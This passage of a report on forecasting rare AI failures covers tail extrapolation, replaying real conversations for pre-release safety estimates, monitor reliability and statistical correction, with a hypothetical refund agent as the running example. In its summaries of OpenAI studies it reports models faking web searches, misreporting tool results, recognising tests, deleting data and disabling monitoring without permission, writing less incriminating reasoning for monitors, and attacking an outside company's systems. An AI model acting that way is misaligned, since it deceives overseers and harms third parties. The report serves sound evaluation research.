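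Holding out data gives a more direct check. With 10,000 scored requests, the company could fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest score among the other 9,900, and repeat this many times. Each forecast extends to a set about 100 times larger than the one used for fitting, the same ratio as going from 1,000 to 100,000, though in a less extreme part of the tail. The company can also remove the ten highest scores, fit the line to the next ten, and see whether the removed scores lie near it.

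A random split can make the check too easy if the requests are related. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used extreme-value theory to forecast worst-query risk from 30% of its 7,725 reworded harmful requests, then checked it on the other 70%. With 25 versions of each request, a random split almost certainly put some version of every request in the fitting set. The researchers conclude that their estimates can model the risk over unseen queries, but the unseen queries in this test were mostly new wordings of requests already in the fitting set, and the held-out set was only 2.3 times the size of the fitting set.

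The refund company should instead keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split. It should also hold out whole types of request, for example by fitting the line without foreign-currency orders and checking whether it predicts their risk. Sun and colleagues similarly withheld the strongest cyclones from a weather model. If the line's predictions are far off for several held-out types, they could be as far off for a type the company hasn't thought of.

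### When to refuse to extrapolate

The company shouldn't extrapolate if it can't measure near misses. If the agent fails either always or never on each request, or if fewer than ten requests have a measurable p, there is too little data to fit the line. The grader's errors can also distort these measurements. At the earlier false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, every request would appear to have a p of at least about 0.0001, and the ten highest scores might reflect the grader's mistakes instead of the agent's.

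The company also shouldn't extrapolate when reasonable choices of tail lead to different decisions. Suppose it will launch only if p stays below 5% for all but one request in 10 million. It would launch based on the normal tail in the table but not based on the Gumbel tail, so it needs more tests before it can decide. It shouldn't extrapolate to attackers who adapt either, since their requests follow no fixed distribution.

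It is harder to judge how far a line can be extended. Jones and colleagues' experiments give some support for extending it by two or three orders of magnitude when the new queries come from the same source as the old ones, but on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecast could be badly wrong within one order of magnitude. A company that has never checked its forecasts against a larger set of real requests should report only the failure rate it measured, the upper bound on that rate, and the number of tests used to calculate them.

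Another option is to search for the rare failures and estimate their probability directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes RARETRAP, a method that needs no access to a model's internals and estimates the probability of severe behaviour under an explicitly defined distribution of prompts. The method uses measurements instead of the assumption about the shape of the tail, but the company still has to show that the defined distribution matches its customers' requests.

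## Comparing the forecast with failures in real use

Once the agent handles real requests, the refund company can compare its forecast with the wrong payments the agent makes. Unlike a modeller of 500-year storms, the company doesn't have to wait long for enough data. But the comparison is a weak test of the forecast if the company can adjust the forecast, or its definition of a failure, after seeing the results.

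### Freezing the forecast and the grader

Earthquake forecasters finalize their forecasts before the test period begins, and the company should do the same before launch. It should leave a dated copy with someone outside the team and record:

- which requests the forecast covers, including the dates and the version of the agent
- whether the rate includes wrong payments that a later safeguard would stop
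- the grader's instructions and the version of any model it uses
- how many real requests the company will check and how it will choose them
- what result would refute the forecast

Safeguards outside the agent are easy to forget when comparing the forecast with observed failures. If a separate fraud check blocks half of the agent's wrong payments, the observed rate will be half the forecast even if the forecast for the agent alone was correct.

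The company needs the same grader before and after launch, because switching to a stricter one would make the agent look worse. Even with the same grader, the comparison can miss a real change. Most of the earlier grader's flags are false alarms, so if the wrong payments in 500,000 requests doubled from five to ten, its flags would rise only from about 55 to 59, less than their chance variation of about 7. People therefore have to review the flags in both samples.

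The company also can't rely on complaints to find the failures. Customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received, so auditors have to check a random sample of decisions.

### Twelve failures when five were expected

Suppose the company forecasts 10 wrong payments per million requests and then audits 500,000 random requests, about a day and a half of traffic. The forecast implies an average of five wrong payments in the audit. Finding 12 would refute the forecast, because a Poisson distribution with mean 5 gives 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. Eight would be consistent with it, since the chance of eight or more is about 13%. At the 5% level, the company would reject the forecast if the auditors found ten or more.

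Passing this test is only moderate evidence that the forecast is right. The auditors will find ten or more wrong payments only 54% of the time if the true rate is twice the forecast, and 93% of the time if it is three times the forecast.

The forecast also has sampling error. Suppose it came from five failures in 500,000 generated requests, and the 12 wrong payments came from the same number of real requests. If generated and real requests had the same failure rate, each of the 17 failures would be equally likely to come from either sample, and the chance that at least 12 came from real traffic would be about 7%. The 12 wrong payments therefore don't show that the generator is at fault, even though they refute the figure of 10 per million. If the forecast had come from 50 failures in 5 million generated requests, the corresponding chance would be only 0.9%, which would be good evidence of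 generator error.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have made this kind of comparison for ChatGPT. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* works as follows:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
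3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of tracked categories.
4. Grade every reply for each category. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same graders on the new model's real replies.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 tracked categories covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine covered behaviour such as inventing facts or misreporting a tool's results. GPT-5 did the grading.

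Because users wrote the openings, the team didn't have to guess what people ask or how they phrase it. However, the forecasts don't apply to business customers, conversations with attached files, or users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, because the sample left them out. The forecasts also cover only one reply, so they miss any misbehaviour that the new model would build up to over several replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

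### What the GPT-5.4 forecasts got right

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in an outside archive on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in its comparison figures.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first used each category's rate for GPT-5.2 unchanged. The second, available for nine categories, used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The team converted a model's score on these prompts into a real-world rate using the relationship between the two in three earlier models.

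The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the chance that the simulation would do better than the other method by at least the observed margin if the two were equally good.

| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| With corrections made after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

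Only the first row consists entirely of forecasts made before release, and neither of its results is significant at the 5% level. The last row shows an advantage over challenging prompts, but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation did better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three model releases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for challenging prompts. Three of the six errors from challenging prompts involved extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. When the team included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for challenging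 prompts.

For 60 forecasts covering three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, without any simulation.

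OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a small median error, a factor of 1.5. But overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates wouldn't change from GPT-5.2. It was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only three of the nine more stable categories, though a developer can't know before launch which categories will be stable.

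The overall result also depended heavily on single categories. The team scored each forecast p against the observed rate θ with

−[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)],

where lower is better, and averaged the scores over categories. The simulation forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 322, and GPT-5.2's had been 268. Without this category, the simulation would have beaten the old rates on average. But without the category for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a large increase, it would have lost by more.

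This score gives very little weight to rare failures. Forecasting 1 in a million when the real rate is 1 in 100,000 is a tenfold error, but the score penalizes it only about 1/75 as much as the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts. As with the average scores weather forecasters use, a method can score well and still be badly wrong about rare events.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

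To find the cause, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This separates the error into two factors:

forecast/real rate = (forecast/rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay/real rate).

The first factor comes from using openings from conversations with the older model, and the second from differences between the simulation and the live service. The first was never larger than about 2.5, so the second must account for at least a factor of 8 in the error on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, a difference it has since fixed.

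Both factors are generator error, so replaying more conversations wouldn't have reduced either. But a developer can measure the second factor before release by replaying the current model's past conversations through that same model. The refund company could run last month's requests through last month's agent in the test environment and check whether it makes the same number of wrong payments that auditors found.

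The first factor was small partly because these were successive versions of the same chatbot. Users might write quite different openings for a product with new abilities. Even with a single model, the rates varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between successive models. The team therefore suggests using only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

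### Agents that use tools

Conversations with an agent are harder to replay because the results of its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent. To measure how realistic the simulation was, it showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending for the same task and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

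This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the simulation gives the right rate for rare failures. The total variation bound allows a large error in such a rate even when the best possible judge can do little better than guess. The team also tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so another judge might notice other differences.

### Whether the model recognises the simulation

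Replaying real chats largely solved the problem that models can recognise artificial tests as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those simulated by replaying real chats. For conventional tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, it did so at least 98.9% of the time.

The team also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it had recognized a test. The reasoning mentioned an ongoing test of the model's alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. It discussed how someone would grade or monitor the model in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of those samples. The rates in simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

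### Failures too rare to check

The researchers also searched the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for types of misbehaviour that weren't on their list, and found none. They assumed that their search would find any type that appeared at least ten times. A type that occurs in 0.003% of conversations, or about one in 35,000, should appear about 20 times, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Under this assumption, there probably wasn't a new type that common.

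The refund agent's mistakes are rarer than that. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 700,000 conversations would contain seven mistakes on average, and the chance of ten or more is only 17%. There is also little evidence that the search is reliable. When the team applied it to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. But this is a single example, and calculator hacking was fairly common at the time.

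A developer can measure rarer failures if it already knows what to look for. The rarest category tracked for GPT-5.4, the model mentioning that it was being tested, occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies. OpenAI says the method can measure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The study didn't check any forecasts at rates that low. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results, but someone would still have to grade about 100 million real conversations to observe ten such failures and check the forecast.

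### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each. They then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with the models' real rates in ChatGPT.

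The forecast was within about a factor of eleven of the real rate in 95% of cases, with a correlation of 0.65. The match is loose, but the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, and people had volunteered them for publication. They also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use. The behaviour came from the new model, so the old conversations didn't have to contain any examples of it.

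In the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background, the average forecast error was about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of this difference, since only about 5% of all forecasts missed by more than a factor of eleven. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

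Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour, but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

They also compared models from four companies. A judge model read each model's replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and marked any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, whose scenarios target serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

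Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations for the agreement. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing to too much, in which case the agreement tells us little about serious misbehaviour. They don't know which is right. Scores on both tests also tended to improve over time, and if newer models are better at nearly everything, most reasonable tests will rank them similarly.

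The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. Even without bias, the refund company could use such a ranking to choose between two models, but not to forecast how many wrong payments either would make.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes simulation results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would violate OpenAI's harassment policy, before any other safeguards. It described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

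OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two months later, forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. It also predicts 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health than in a simulation of GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two could still appear to have changed.

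The card also reports how closely failure rates matched the real ones when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This comparison measures how the replay differs from the live service but doesn't test a forecast. OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It could have avoided this problem by keeping a working copy of the old graders and settings.

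One forecast got a rough check against real use. The simulation predicted that, as a coding agent for OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. Such actions include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling monitoring. OpenAI reports increases of similar magnitude in its monitoring of employees' actual use.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Treating the counts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% for the reduction, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Even with a perfect monitor, each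 model's true rate of such actions could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, by the rule of three.

The monitor may not detect both models' failures equally well. It relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's failures but only 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models failed equally often. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a frozen grader can catch a different share of each new model's failures, so people need to recheck it against known failures every time.

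Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic simulation. Comparing Astra's simulated tasks with its own real ones would show how much each contributes. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

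A simulation can also omit the setting in which a serious failure occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attempting very difficult hacking exercises attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Replaying ordinary chats or employees' coding tasks would probably not have predicted this, because few of them resemble such exercises. To predict it, OpenAI would have had to include its own evaluations in the target distribution.

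### Simulated traffic and recorded crashes

Traffic researchers have an advantage in checking their simulators, because police and insurers record crashes independently. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), from the group behind the accelerated highway tests, describes a simulator of ordinary traffic that learned from recorded vehicle movements how drivers react to one another. The researchers compared the simulator with real data on crash rate, crash types, crash severity and near misses, and on everyday behaviour such as speed, distance and yielding.

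The simulator was also designed to produce dangerous events at realistic frequencies. If a developer tunes a simulator using the observed crash rate, agreement with that rate is no longer an independent test, as with the corrected rainfall in Norway. Crashes at another junction or in a later year would be a better test.

Even then, one junction has few crashes. Suppose a simulator predicts 40 in five years and police record 30. If the prediction were correct, the chance of recording 30 or fewer would be about 6%, so a prediction a third above the recorded count would pass a test at the 5% level. Researchers could pool many junctions to get a larger count, but a simulator that predicts too many crashes at some and too few at others could still match the total.

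### Correcting a large sample with a small one

If simulated and real outcomes sometimes differ, the company can use a small set of real outcomes to correct the estimate from a large simulation. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let f(x) be 1 if the simulation predicts a failure on request x and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the real outcome. With N simulated requests and n real ones that auditors have checked, the estimate is

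p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

The first part is the failure rate in the large simulation. The second is the simulation's average error on the n checked requests, which the company also has to replay.

This works well for common failures. Suppose the agent needlessly asks for an order number in 20% of simulated requests. Auditors check 1,000 real requests and find that the agent made this mistake only in real use in 40 of them and only in the replay in 10. The correction is (40 − 10)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 23%. If the simulation is very large, the standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 points using the 1,000 real requests alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulation would take about 3,600 real checks.

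The method assumes that both samples have the same mix of requests. If the large sample comes from a generator with mix Q instead of the target distribution P, the estimate approaches

p + E_Q[f(x)] − E_P[f(x)],

so it still contains the error caused by the wrong mix. The company has to replay real requests or weight the generated ones correctly.

If wrong payments occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000, 1,000 real checks will almost certainly contain none, and the simulation will almost certainly predict none for those requests. The correction and its estimated standard error are then both zero, which makes the result look far more precise than it is. By the rule of three, the simulation could still be missing wrong payments on up to 1 request in 333, or 30,000 a month.

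With many more checks, the benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts individual failures. If it predicts 90% of wrong payments and raises no false alarms, the company needs about 1 million real checks, instead of 10 million, for a standard error of 10% of the failure rate. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 request in 10,000, the company needs about 100 million, ten times as many as without the simulation. An improved version of the method multiplies the predictions by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. With these false alarms, the best factor is about 0.08, and the company needs only about 7% fewer checks than without the simulation.

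If the company can make only 1,000 real checks, it will learn more by using them on the hard requests from the earlier example, where the agent fails 1% of the time. The auditors would find about ten wrong payments. If the forecast for these requests had been 2%, or 20 failures, finding ten would be strong evidence against it, since the chance of ten or fewer would be about 1%. The checks would not show how often the agent fails on easy requests.
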